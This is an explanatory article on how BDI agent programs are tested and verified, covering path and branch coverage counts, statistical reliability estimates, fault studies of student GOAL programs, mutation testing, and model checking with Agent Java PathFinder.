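| 363 | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 776 | 2.5 × 10¹²³ | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 627 | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ |

Few procedural programs come near these maxima. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4. Of the 366,080 with nine statements, only 16 have the maximum of 27, and the average is 5.95. These averages cover every program the grammar allows, which may differ from what programmers write, but they suggest that the comparison credits procedural programs with more paths than they typically have.

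For the smallest programs in the table, the difference matters in practice. At a thousand tests per second, all-paths testing would take at most 81 days for a procedural program with 62 statements and nearly 800 years for the BDI program. For the larger sizes, the difference no longer matters in practice, because neither 10⁵⁷ nor 10¹⁰⁷ tests can be run, and a million tests would cover almost none of the paths in either case.

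Winikoff and Cranefield suggest that all-paths coverage has a reputation for being impractical mainly because loops create infinitely many paths. Their table shows that covering every path can be infeasible even without loops. Yet engineers test ordinary programs with hundreds of statements and are often right to rely on them. If testing gave no assurance unless it covered every path, it would give none for much of that software either.

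The comparison is also between programs of the same size that behave differently. The go-home agent has nine actions and 165 paths, whereas a procedural program with nine statements can have at most 27. A procedural program that recovered from the same failures in the same orders would have to be longer, and it would have the same 165 paths. So the number of paths comes from the flexibility of the behaviour, and BDI languages let programmers write a great deal of flexible behaviour in a small program. The length of the code may therefore be a poor guide to the testing effort.

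### Why the order of events matters

Winikoff and Cranefield chose such a demanding criterion because an agent's earlier actions change the situation in which its later plans run. A plan that works when the agent tries it first may not work after another plan has failed halfway. For example, the go-home agent may try to cycle home from the station while its bicycle is at the office, a fault that testing the cycling plan on its own would not reveal.

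This is a good argument against testing each plan only once, but a weaker one for testing every path, since many faults depend on only a small part of what happened earlier. The 18 paths on which the go-home agent succeeds with its second plan include every way one plan can fail, followed by each of the other two plans. A tester who tried to run those 18 would find the bicycle fault without running the other 147. Some faults appear only after a longer history, and there is no general rule for how long, but testers are not limited to running every path or none.

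Far fewer tests would be needed if a sub-goal behaved in the same way whatever the agent did before. A tester could then test each sub-goal separately and afterwards treat it as a single action that either succeeds or fails. In the regular tree with 21 goals and 62 actions, each of the 16 goals at the bottom would need 6 tests. Each of the five goals above them would have two plans with five steps each, and would need 62 tests. The total would be 16 × 6 + 5 × 62 = 406 tests instead of 25 trillion. Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that testers can rely on this, because it is difficult to ensure that tests of a sub-goal cover all the situations in which the agent may attempt it. The saving is so large that it would be worth designing plans to make sub-goals independent of history where possible, for example by having each plan check where the agent is before it acts.

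### Covering every branch

The all-edges criterion is much less demanding. It requires the tests together to use every edge in a graph of the program. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) calculates the smallest number of tests that satisfies this criterion for a BDI program, using a graph with one exit for success and one for failure.

An action on its own needs two tests, one in which it succeeds and one in which it fails. For a piece of program *P* followed by another piece *Q*, the rule is

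tests(*P*; *Q*) = failures(*P*) + max(successes(*P*), tests(*Q*))

Here failures(*P*) and successes(*P*) are the numbers of tests in which *P* fails and succeeds. A test in which *P* fails never reaches *Q*, so it cannot cover any of *Q*. A test in which *P* succeeds continues into *Q* and covers part of both, so the rule takes the larger of two numbers instead of multiplying them. A plan with four actions therefore needs five tests, one for the failure of each action and one in which all four succeed.

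For a goal, the rule deals separately with each plan that could come first. If that plan succeeds, the run ends. If it fails, the run continues with the remaining plans, and one test can cover both a failure of that plan and a branch of what follows. In the go-home program, Plan A comes first in 12 tests. It succeeds in one and fails in 11, because it takes 11 tests to cover what the agent can do next with Plans B and C. Plan B comes first in 13 tests and Plan C in 12, for a total of 37, compared with 165 for all-paths.

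These 37 tests run the plans in every order, but they can miss the bicycle fault. Among the 11 tests in which Plan A fails first, six continue with cycling and five with the bus. In all six cycling tests, Plan A could fail at its first step, before the agent has left the office, and the bus tests could cover the failures at the station. The tests would then cover every branch without the agent ever trying to cycle home from the station. The all-paths criterion rules this out because it requires tests that combine each failure of Plan A with each way of continuing.

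### Results for the larger trees

Winikoff's 2017 version of the analysis gives the following results for the four regular trees. Its procedural programs can include exception handlers, which run when other code reports an error and are the closest thing in an ordinary language to trying another plan. Each procedural figure is the largest number of tests that any program of that size could need.

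| Actions or statements | BDI program | Procedural, no exception handlers | Procedural, 1% exception handlers | Procedural, unlimited exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 | 1,892 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 | 65,704 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 | 300,701 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 | 196,252 |

The program with 627 actions has about 10¹⁸⁵ paths, but 10,777 tests are enough to take every branch. At one minute per test, they would take just over a week. Whether testing a BDI program is feasible depends almost entirely on which criterion the tester uses. Winikoff describes all-paths as conservative and all-edges as optimistic, and notes that software engineers generally regard all-edges as the minimum. A suite that meets the all-edges criterion runs all the code but can still miss faults, as the missing bus fare shows.

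The figures for unlimited exception handlers come from what Winikoff calls pathological programs, in which handlers are nested deeply around single statements. Surveys of object-oriented programs have found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements are exception handlers, so the 1% column is the realistic comparison. In that column, the BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases. The fourth is the tree with 776 actions, which has only two plans per goal. Winikoff observed in 2016 that the gap between BDI and procedural programs widens as the number of plans per goal increases.

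This comparison is less secure than the one for all-paths. The 2016 paper gave lower figures for the same four BDI programs (78, 2,961, 808 and 4,767). By those figures, the BDI program needs more tests than the procedural one with 1% exception handlers in only two of the four cases. Both sets of figures support the claim that all-edges needs vastly fewer tests than all-paths. For all-paths, Winikoff found that BDI programs need more tests than procedural programs even when the procedural programs may contain any number of exception handlers.

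Failure handling affects the two criteria very differently. It accounts for most of the paths in the earlier counts, so Winikoff and Cranefield considered disabling it to make testing easier. They rejected the idea because an agent that cannot recover from failure has lost one of the main benefits of the BDI approach. Winikoff found that disabling failure handling would not significantly reduce the number of tests for all-edges, so a team testing for branch coverage would make its agent less robust and save few tests.

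### Estimating how often the program goes wrong

Coverage criteria measure how much of a program the tests exercise. A tester can instead estimate how often the program will make errors in use, by running it on cases drawn at random from realistic conditions and judging each run. An error here means incorrect behaviour, whether or not the agent achieved its goal.

If the program behaves incorrectly in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* runs is

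(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 2,995, this comes to 5%. So if 3,000 runs produce no errors, either the program errs in fewer than 0.1% of runs or the tester has seen a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say that the error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The number of paths does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for a program with one path as for one with 10¹⁰⁷. The accuracy of an opinion poll likewise depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Most of the 10¹⁰⁷ paths are so unlikely that the agent will never follow them, and an error on a path does no harm unless the agent follows that path. The user cares about the combined probability of all the paths on which the agent behaves incorrectly, and the sample gives a bound on that probability. This is the strongest objection to the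 inference that testing is infeasible because there are many paths.

The method requires a person or program to judge 3,000 runs correctly. The result applies only to the version tested, so the tester must start again after a change to the plan library. The runs must also be independent, which is hard to arrange for an agent that keeps its beliefs from one goal to the next. If an agent works for a month without a restart and its behaviour depends on the beliefs it has acquired in that time, each run is a month long, and the tester needs 3,000 simulated months.

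### Very rare errors

The number of test runs needed grows in proportion to the reliability the tester wants to show. The following figures are for 95% confidence with no errors observed.

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed | Time at ten minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7 months |
| one in a billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

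A workflow agent whose mistakes a clerk can correct may need no more than the second row, but some systems need the last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil aircraft, and a requirement a thousand times stricter for a processor on urban trains. They estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the first requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

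Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected time to see one failure is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they point out that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such systems.

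Simulation can run faster than real time, which helps most when the system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli assume that a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second. At that rate, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days. A BDI agent that handles one goal a day is much closer to the slow end than a flight controller is. However, Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that judging whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. An agent's run may also involve hundreds of actions in a simulated world, which would be hard to complete in a tenth of a second.

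*Reliability growth models* are meant to reduce the testing needed by extrapolating from the times between failures as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years on average.

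Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and less rewarding to fix. In their data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

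According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### When conditions change

The estimate is valid only for the conditions the tester drew the runs from. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable in one environment than in another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was, so testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

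The bicycle fault shows how a reported error rate can stop being true when conditions change. Suppose that trains are delayed on 1% of evenings when the agent sets off for the station, and that it tries to cycle on 5% of those delayed evenings. It makes the mistake in 0.05% of runs, so it has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without an error. If it does, the tester would correctly report an error rate below 0.1%. If a new timetable then causes delays on 20% of evenings, the unchanged program makes the mistake in 1% of runs, ten times the reported limit.

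This limitation is more serious for BDI programs than for software with a steady workload, because engineers choose BDI programs largely for settings where circumstances change. A tester can include delays, strikes and snow in the sample more often than they occur in practice, and can estimate the error rate separately for each. This protects against changes in how often known conditions arise, but not against conditions the tester did not think to include. An agent that meets such a condition will probably run its plans in an order that no test has tried.

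## How are BDI programs tested in practice, and what do the tests find?

To test a BDI program, a tester gives the agent its starting beliefs, posts a goal, decides how each action turns out and judges the run. A *stub* usually replaces the outside world. This small piece of code reports the success or failure that the tester chose in advance for each action, and supplies new percepts (sensor readings) at set moments.

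### One test of the go-home agent

In this example, an interpreter tries applicable plans in the order train, bicycle, bus. The following test covers an evening when the train plan fails and it has started to rain.

| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | a train is imminent; it is not raining; the agent has a bicycle |
| Goal | go home |
| Action results | walking to the station succeeds; checking the train fails; all later actions succeed |
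| Change during the run | the percept "raining" arrives during the walk to the station |
| Correct run | the agent takes the bus and gets home, and never cycles in the rain |

The agent should start on the train plan, abandon it at the second step, find that the rain rules out the bicycle and take the bus. The last row needs both of its parts because, if the programmer had left "it is not raining" out of the bicycle plan, the agent would cycle home in the rain, the stub would report success and the goal would still be achieved.

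The result of this test depends on when, and whether, the rain percept arrives. If it arrives just after the interpreter has picked the next plan, a correct program sets off by bicycle and the test fails. The tester then has to decide whether the fault is in the program or in the test. If the percept never arrives, the agent tries to cycle home from the station without its bicycle, but the test reveals this fault only if the stub keeps track of where the bicycle is instead of letting every attempt at cycling succeed.

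### Covering plans and steps

In 1999, Low, Chen and Rönnquist proposed coverage criteria for BDI agents and a tool called BDITESTER to generate the test cases. *Mutation Testing for Jason Agents* (Huang, Alexander and Clark, 2014) describes these criteria as based on plans and on nodes, the steps inside a plan. The simplest such criteria require the tests to run every plan, or every step of every plan, at least once.

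Three tests are enough to do both for the go-home agent:

- A train is due, and the agent takes it.
- No train is due, the evening is dry, and the agent cycles.
- No train is due, the evening is dry, the agent has no bicycle, and it takes the bus.

These tests run all nine actions without a failure, so the agent never needs a second plan and its failure handling goes untested. The 37 tests that cover every branch do at least make each action fail once.

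Savarimuthu and Winikoff raise a more general objection in *Mutation Operators for the GOAL Agent Language*, which is that coverage shows that a piece of code ran, but not that the tests would have exposed a mistake in it.

### Using the design as an oracle

In Prometheus, a method for designing agent systems before programming them, the designer records which event triggers each plan and which further events the plan posts. A tester can then compare the running program with this design, which serves as the test oracle that a BDI program otherwise lacks.

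Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham generate tests this way. Their method identifies the units to test, works out from the design how they depend on one another, orders the tests and generates the inputs. The order matters because a plan can fail when something it depends on is faulty. If the go-home agent's "catch the train" step were a goal with its own plans, a tester would want to test those plans before attributing a failure to Plan A. In *Debugging and Testing of Multi-Agent Systems using Design Artefacts*, Poutakidis, Winikoff and colleagues combine a test generator with a debugger that monitors a running system. Both tools rely on the design.

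Padgham, Zhang, Thangarajah and Miller later built an oracle from such designs. They drew up a *fault model*, a list of the kinds of mistake a tester should expect. Each of its 11 types is a mismatch between design and code, such as a plan with a different trigger in each. Winikoff (2014) reports in *Novice Programmers’ Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs* that they tried the oracle on 13 student programs for a contest in which agents search a grid for gold, and on a weather-alert system written by a research assistant. They found eight of the 11 types, with relatively few false alarms.

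This oracle checks the program against its design, so it can miss errors in the design itself. If the designer gave the bicycle plan the condition "not raining and has a bicycle", and the programmer copied it faithfully, the oracle will not flag a fault when the agent tries to cycle from the station. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, and look for faults in the implementation without testing whether the system meets its business requirements.

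Rehman, Nadeem and Sindhu (2019), in *Towards Automated Testing of Multi-Agent Systems Using Prometheus Design Models*, also start from Prometheus designs, but generate tests for the whole system. They aim to cover its goals as well as its plans, and propose their own fault model.

### Searching for hard cases

In 2009, Nguyen and colleagues proposed using evolutionary search to find difficult test cases that a tester can't identify from the agent's design. The search starts with random test cases, runs the agent on each and scores how badly it did. It then keeps the cases where the agent did worst, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats.

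For the go-home agent, a test case could list when trains stop, rain starts and buses go on strike, and its score could be how late the agent gets home. After some rounds, the search would probably favour cases where each failure comes as late as possible, which a tester might not think to write.

The search needs a score that gets gradually worse as the agent gets closer to failing. Lateness works well as such a score. A condition that is either true or false, such as whether the agent tried to cycle without its bicycle, gives the search no way to rank test cases until one happens to trigger the fault. The tester must also have thought of the right thing to score.

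### What goes wrong in GOAL programs

The most detailed figures on faults concern the agent language GOAL. A GOAL agent has beliefs and goals, but its program consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this", whereas the languages described so far use plans with a sequence of steps. In each cycle, the interpreter by default carries out the first applicable rule in the list. A separate set of rules turns percepts into beliefs.

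Winikoff examined 55 GOAL programs that first-year students at Delft had written for an assignment in which an agent explores rooms, finds coloured blocks and delivers them to a drop zone in a required order. He ran more than 7,300 tests. Nearly all came from listing every way to place three or four blocks, each in one of three colours, in three rooms (9³ = 729 and 9⁴ = 6,561 arrangements). A program passed if it delivered the required blocks in every run, even if it also delivered some wrong ones.

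Four programs would not run, ten passed and 41 failed. Winikoff repaired the failing programs with as few changes as he could and counted each change as a fault. He left out five that needed more than ten changes, because there were too many ways to fix them. These were the most common faults in the other 36.

| Fault | Programs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Rules in the wrong order | 19 |
| Condition too weak, so the rule applies when it should not | 15 |
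| Two external actions in one rule, where GOAL allows one | 9 |
| Missing action | 8 |
| Condition too strong, so the rule does not apply when it should | 7 |

In 31 of the 36 programs, at least one fault concerned a condition or the order of the rules. Winikoff treats the two as related, since the order makes no difference if only one rule can apply at a time. The corresponding mistake in a language with plans is a wrong context condition, as in the bicycle plan. Faults in conditions are hard to find by running each rule once, because the rule may work correctly but be used at the wrong time.

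In an earlier check of the same 55 programs, Savarimuthu and Winikoff used only arrangements of two and three blocks. They found no bugs in 15 programs, while the later study found none in ten. Most likely, five programs could handle one or two deliveries but not three. If so, those five had bugs despite passing roughly 800 tests, including every arrangement of two or three blocks.

### Detecting failures automatically

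Winikoff's repairs took a lot of time. In *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs* (2016), Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker aimed to detect failures automatically, and tested their method on 20 of the same student programs. They attach test conditions to *modules*, groups of rules that the agent enters and leaves as a unit, because they found tests of single rules or plans too fine-grained to be useful.

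A module can have a pre-condition, which must hold when the agent enters it, and a post-condition, which must hold when the agent leaves. Conditions on what happens in between use one of two operators. "Never *p*" fails as soon as *p* is true. "*p* leads to *q*" requires that whenever *p* holds, *q* holds in some later state, and the tool can check this only when the module or the test ends. Koeman and colleagues left out the rest of temporal logic so that ordinary agent programmers could write the tests.

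They also supply templates. One requires that every percept lead to the matching belief. Another forbids two goals of the same type at once, such as going to two different blocks. A third requires that a reason for an action, which the tester must supply, lead to that action.

A tester can take reasons for actions from the program itself. If the program has a rule for putting down a block when the agent is holding one in the drop zone, the tester can require that holding a block there lead to putting it down. This catches a rule that never runs because an earlier rule always runs instead, but it misses a mistake in the rule's condition because the test contains the same mistake.

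| Kind of failure | Found by hand | Found with the test framework | Of these, still needed inspection by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts | 25 | 33 | 4 |
| Goals | 20 | 29 | 1 |
| Actions | 37 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 82 | 102 | 10 |

The templates for percepts and duplicate goals revealed 14 of the 20 additional failures. A tester can fill in these templates almost mechanically, so starting with them takes little effort. Koeman and colleagues suggest that people who inspect runs by hand tend to look first at what the agent does and neglect how it updates its beliefs. They also credit repeated runs with helping to find the additional failures, since each run can reveal different ones.

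The ten failures in the last column occur only when the agent stops while its environment keeps running, for example because a developer has paused the agent. Percepts then pile up, and the agent perceives in a single cycle that it has left one room and entered another. The automated tests never paused the agent, so they didn't produce this situation. It might also arise without a pause if the computer is overloaded.

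Koeman and colleagues then tried ten programs by other programmers, with stricter requirements, and found 53 failures. The most common type, with 16 cases, was an agent adopting a goal it should not have had. They also found four failures in a program for a cleaning robot. They report that the method detected all failures in these samples, meaning that the repaired programs met their requirements when tested. Nobody had an independent list of the faults in the two later samples, so this result does not account for faults that never showed up in a run. They leave open how many times a tester should repeat each test.

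### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation testing* measures how well a set of tests detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if it behaves differently from the original program in at least one test. The score is the share of mutants killed.

One mutant of the go-home program drops "it is not raining" from the bicycle plan. The three tests that covered every plan and step do not kill it, because all three can take place on dry evenings. The test with the failed train and the rain kills it, because the mutant cycles where the original takes the bus. A tester can use a surviving mutant to identify which test is missing.

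The method assumes that programmers write programs that are nearly right, so small changes resemble real mistakes. It also assumes that tests good enough to find simple faults will find most complicated ones. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no test can kill them. No program can identify all of these, so someone has to remove them by hand.

The rules for making changes, called *mutation operators*, depend on the language. Savarimuthu and Winikoff derived theirs for GOAL by adapting a technique from chemical engineering. To find hazards in a plant, engineers ask what would happen at each component with none of the intended flow, only part of it, or the reverse. Applied to a program's list of rules, "part of" suggests deleting a rule and "reverse" suggests swapping two neighbouring rules.

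They then asked whether such changes could have produced the mistakes in the student programs. Of 36 buggy programs, 27 had faults only in the parts of GOAL that the operators cover, and the operators could have produced all the faults in 16 of these. Most of the other 11 contained extra code, which the operators never add because there are too many possible additions. Four operators accounted for 71% of the changes: swapping neighbouring rules, deleting a rule, deleting part of a condition and deleting an action.

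The evidence for the two assumptions is mixed. Three-quarters of the buggy programs were within six changes of a correct one, which Savarimuthu and Winikoff take as support for the first assumption. Only seven of the 36 were a single change away, so much depends on the second assumption, which they did not test directly.

Huang and colleagues proposed 24 mutation operators for Jason. Thirteen of them alter the larger parts of a program, for example by deleting a plan, deleting its whole context condition or swapping two steps in its body. One of these 13 mimics a one-character slip by replacing the symbol for "achieve this goal before continuing" with the symbol for "pursue this goal alongside the rest of the plan". The other 11 operators alter the logic and arithmetic inside conditions. Their tool, muJason, implements only the first 13, so it can delete the bicycle plan's whole condition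 but cannot delete only the part about rain.

With muJason, the tester writes code to decide when a mutant counts as killed and limits how many reasoning cycles each copy may run, since agents often run indefinitely. Huang and colleagues used the tool on a small Jason system with tests that met a combination of existing coverage criteria, and some mutants survived. This is direct evidence, though from one small program, that tests can meet coverage criteria and still miss simple faults.

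A test suite with a perfect mutation score could still miss the bicycle fault, because the original program lacks the condition that the bicycle be where the agent is. A tool that only deletes and rearranges existing code will not produce a mutant with that condition, so it gives the tester no reason to write the test that would expose the fault. Mutation testing also compares each mutant with the original, so somebody still has to judge whether the original behaved correctly.

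Huang and Alexander (2015) changed how the interpreter runs a program without changing the program itself. Their method covers Jason, GOAL and 2APL, and represents mistakes programmers make when they misunderstand the language. Such misunderstandings are easy to imagine because platforms respond so differently to a failed plan. For example, a programmer used to automatic retries might write a Jason program with no failure plans, and a test in which no plan fails would not reveal the problem.

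### How much evidence there is

The evidence that these methods work on real BDI systems is thin. The studies with fault counts date from about 2013 to 2016 and rely mainly on student programs, many of them solutions to the same assignment. Students probably make some mistakes that professionals do not, and the median program in Winikoff's collection has about 220 lines, which gives little idea of what happens in a large plan library. There appear to be no comparable studies from 2025 or 2026 for Jason, GOAL or JaCaMo, which combines Jason with tools for programming the agents' environment and organisation.

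Surveys describe a similar shortage. *Análise sobre testes automatizados para sistemas multiagentes BDI* (2015) reviewed automated testing and found few tools, none of them designed for systems written in BDI languages. Huang (2016) still saw a lack of techniques for judging how well a set of tests detects faults. *Test case generation for agent-based models* (2021), a systematic review that was not limited to BDI programs, found 24 relevant studies among 464 search results. Most of the techniques in these studies could test the functions of single agents and their integration, but few could test the behaviour of a whole society of agents.

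Savarimuthu and Winikoff quote a report from industry on an agent system for steel production. The system did very well in all its tests, but releasing it would have required testing every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes.

### Why passing sub-goal tests is not enough

Most of these methods test a program in pieces, such as individual plans or modules. This takes far fewer tests than covering every path, but a test of a sub-goal starts from beliefs and surroundings that the tester chose. In the full program, the agent may reach the same sub-goal after a history that none of those tests set up.

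For example, in one of the student programs in Winikoff's collection, the agent picked up block 44 in Room A1 and delivered it to the drop zone. It then returned to Room A1 and kept trying to go to block 44, although the block was no longer there. The rule for choosing a block looked for one of the required colour in the current room but did not check the agent's record of delivered blocks.

A test of "fetch a block" with fresh beliefs would pass, as would a test of "deliver a block". The fault appears only when the agent has delivered one block and needs another of the same colour. Every step before the loop is correct, so a tester would find nothing wrong with the first delivery, however closely they examined it.

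Testing a sub-goal from every possible starting state is rarely feasible. The Daimler workflow program had about 100 context variables. Even if each could only be true or false, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Most would never arise in practice, but to identify those that do, the tester needs to know what the rest of the program can do before it reaches the sub-goal, which testing in pieces was supposed to make unnecessary.

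Testers can reduce the problem by writing down the assumptions behind each piece as pre-conditions. Koeman and colleagues' tool checks a module's pre-conditions each time the agent enters it, including in runs of the whole program. If the bicycle plan had its own module with the pre-condition "the bicycle is where the agent is", a full run that reached the plan from the station would stop there and show which assumption was false. The tester would still need a run in which the train fails, the evening stays dry and the agent chooses the bicycle next.

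## How does Agent Java PathFinder check a BDI program?

A model checker explores every way that the program and its modelled environment can behave, so it can find cases that a tester hasn't thought of, such as the evening when the train fails and the rain holds off. For a BDI program, it must also inspect the agent's beliefs and goals as it does so, because many useful properties refer to them. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this by running the agent program itself, whereas earlier tools first translated the program into another language.

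### From translation to a shared layer

The early work was on AgentSpeak. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2006), in *Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking*, describe tools that automatically translate an AgentSpeak program into either Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin, or Java, which the model checker Java PathFinder can run. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), translating to Promela required a variant of AgentSpeak called AgentSpeak(F).

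Promela has no beliefs, goals or plans, so the translation had to encode them in Promela's data types. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) recall in *Model checking agent programming languages* that the resulting models were very difficult to understand, and that writing such translations was tedious and error-prone. An error in a translation could invalidate the result, because Spin would then verify a Promela model that behaves differently from the agent program. Checking programs in GOAL or 3APL would have required another translation and changes to the language for stating properties.

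In 2006, researchers at Durham and Liverpool started a project, Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL), to avoid this repetition. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes a shared layer between the agent languages and the model checker. To add a language, someone writes an interpreter with the layer's tools, which also connect it to the model checker. An interpreter for a small language named SAAPL took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two weeks. The framework was still much slower than Spin on the one example that the project compared.

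### Java PathFinder

A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which is software that carries out compiled Java instructions. When the program could continue in several ways, for example because two threads are both ready to run, an ordinary virtual machine follows only one. NASA's Java PathFinder (JPF) is a virtual machine that follows every option by saving the program's state at each choice, following one option as far as it goes, then restoring the saved state and following the next.

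By default, JPF looks for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions. Many BDI interpreters are Java programs, so in principle JPF could run one directly. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues give two reasons why this would not work well. JPF would have no straightforward way to identify which data were the agent's beliefs or goals, and it would need a prohibitive amount of time and memory, partly because it would also explore irrelevant code such as the parser.

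### The Agent Infrastructure Layer

The shared layer is the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a Java library for building interpreters for BDI languages. It provides a store of beliefs, a plan library, a set of intentions, and an inbox and outbox for messages. It also has rules for common operations, such as selecting an intention, finding the applicable plans or adding a belief. A developer builds an interpreter by arranging these rules into a reasoning cycle and writing any others the language needs.

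The most complicated structure is the intention, which the AIL stores as a stack of rows. Dennis and colleagues use the example of an agent that is cleaning a room. It has found a plan for getting to Room 1, and its intention looks like this:

| Goal that led to the step | Step |
|---|---|
| go to Room 1 | plan a route |
| go to Room 1 | follow the route |
| go to Room 1 | enter the room |
| clean | vacuum Room 1 |

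The interpreter works from the top of the stack down. If a step is a goal, the interpreter puts the steps of the plan chosen for it on top of the stack. Each row can also hold a condition that must be true before the agent takes the step, and the values assigned to the plan's variables.

The AIL reads an agent's goals from the first column instead of keeping a separate list. The cleaning agent has the goals "go to Room 1" and "clean", each for as long as it appears in some row. When the last step of a plan is a further goal and the interpreter removes that step from the stack, the original goal might no longer appear in any row. A check would then wrongly find that the agent had dropped it. Dennis and Farwer solved this in Gwendolen by replacing the removed step with one that does nothing.

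### Interpreters built on the AIL

Dennis and Farwer created Gwendolen to test the AIL and to supply a default set of rules for other languages. In 2008 they wrote that it was not meant for real programming, but it has since become one of the framework's main languages. Its reasoning cycle has six stages:

1. Select an intention.
2. Find the applicable plans, or continue with the plan already under way.
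3. Select a plan.
4. Carry out the step at the top of the intention.
5. Take in new percepts.
6. Read new messages.

The agent therefore carries out only one step of a plan per cycle, which affects what a check can detect.

GOAL fits the AIL less directly because its programs consist of rules. The GOAL interpreter treats each rule as a plan with no trigger and obtains the agent's goals from the agent's intentions. Because all the interpreters share the same structures, AJPF can also check a system in which agents written in different languages work together. Dennis and colleagues report checking such a system with Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL agents.

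According to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), the main languages in the current framework are Gwendolen, a Gwendolen variant for hybrid autonomous systems, and GOAL. The July 2024 release runs only on Java 8, which dates from 2014, because its bundled copy of JPF does not work with later versions.

### AJPF

AJPF connects the interpreters to JPF. It adds a language for stating properties of agents and can check properties that involve time. JPF had dropped support for such properties when it became open source. AJPF's controller runs an agent for one reasoning cycle, checks the property and then continues with the next cycle.

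A platform without an AIL interpreter can also connect to AJPF if somebody writes the code that defines for AJPF what counts as a belief, a goal and so on. Dennis and colleagues mention JACK as a candidate, but they expect that checking it this way would be inefficient and that AJPF might be unable to handle even small JACK programs.

### Stating properties

A property in AJPF combines simple statements about agents with the temporal operators. There are five kinds of simple statement.

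| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(*agent*, *f*) | *f* follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| G(*agent*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's current goals |
| I(*agent*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(*agent*, *f*) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and this agent performed it |
| P(*f*) | *f* is a percept that is true in the environment |

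The logical operators are "not" and "or", which can also express "and" and "if … then". The basic temporal operators are "until" and "release". "*p* until *q*" requires that *q* eventually become true and that *p* hold at every moment before then. "*p* release *q*" requires that *q* hold up to and including the moment *p* becomes true, or forever if *p* never does. "Eventually" and "always" are special cases of these operators. For example, "eventually *p*" means the same as "true until *p*", because "true" always holds and so places no condition on the moments before *p*.

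With these pieces, an engineer can write the following property:

Always (if G(*agent*, *f*), then eventually A(*agent*, *f*))

This property requires that whenever the agent has the goal *f*, it later performs the action *f*. Dennis and colleagues checked a property of this form for agents that bid for tasks.

The exact definition of an operator can change the result of a check. In Dennis and Farwer's 2008 version, A(*agent*, *f*) was true if the agent had performed *f* at any time in the run. In the 2011 version, it is true only until another action changes the environment. Consider the property "always, if the agent believes it is home, it has ridden the train", where A(*agent*, *ride*) expresses "it has ridden the train". An agent that rides home and then feeds the cat satisfies this property under the 2008 definition but violates it under the 2011 one.

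By design, the language also cannot express one agent's beliefs about what another agent believes, and its statements cannot contain variables. Without variables, a user has to write "the agent believes it is holding some block" by naming every block, joined by "or".

### Looking up a belief

In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. An agent therefore believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which is also true in all those worlds. A tool that used this definition would have to identify those worlds and examine each one.

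To decide whether B(*agent*, *home*) is true, AJPF looks for "home" in the agent's store of beliefs. If the program contains inference rules, such as "if I am in the kitchen, I am home", AJPF applies those too. It attributes no other conclusions to the agent, however obvious.

If a program has an AIL interpreter, the interpreter uses this same lookup to test the context conditions of plans. A check therefore concerns the beliefs that determine what the agent does. If a language has a different notion of belief, the author of its interpreter can replace the lookup.

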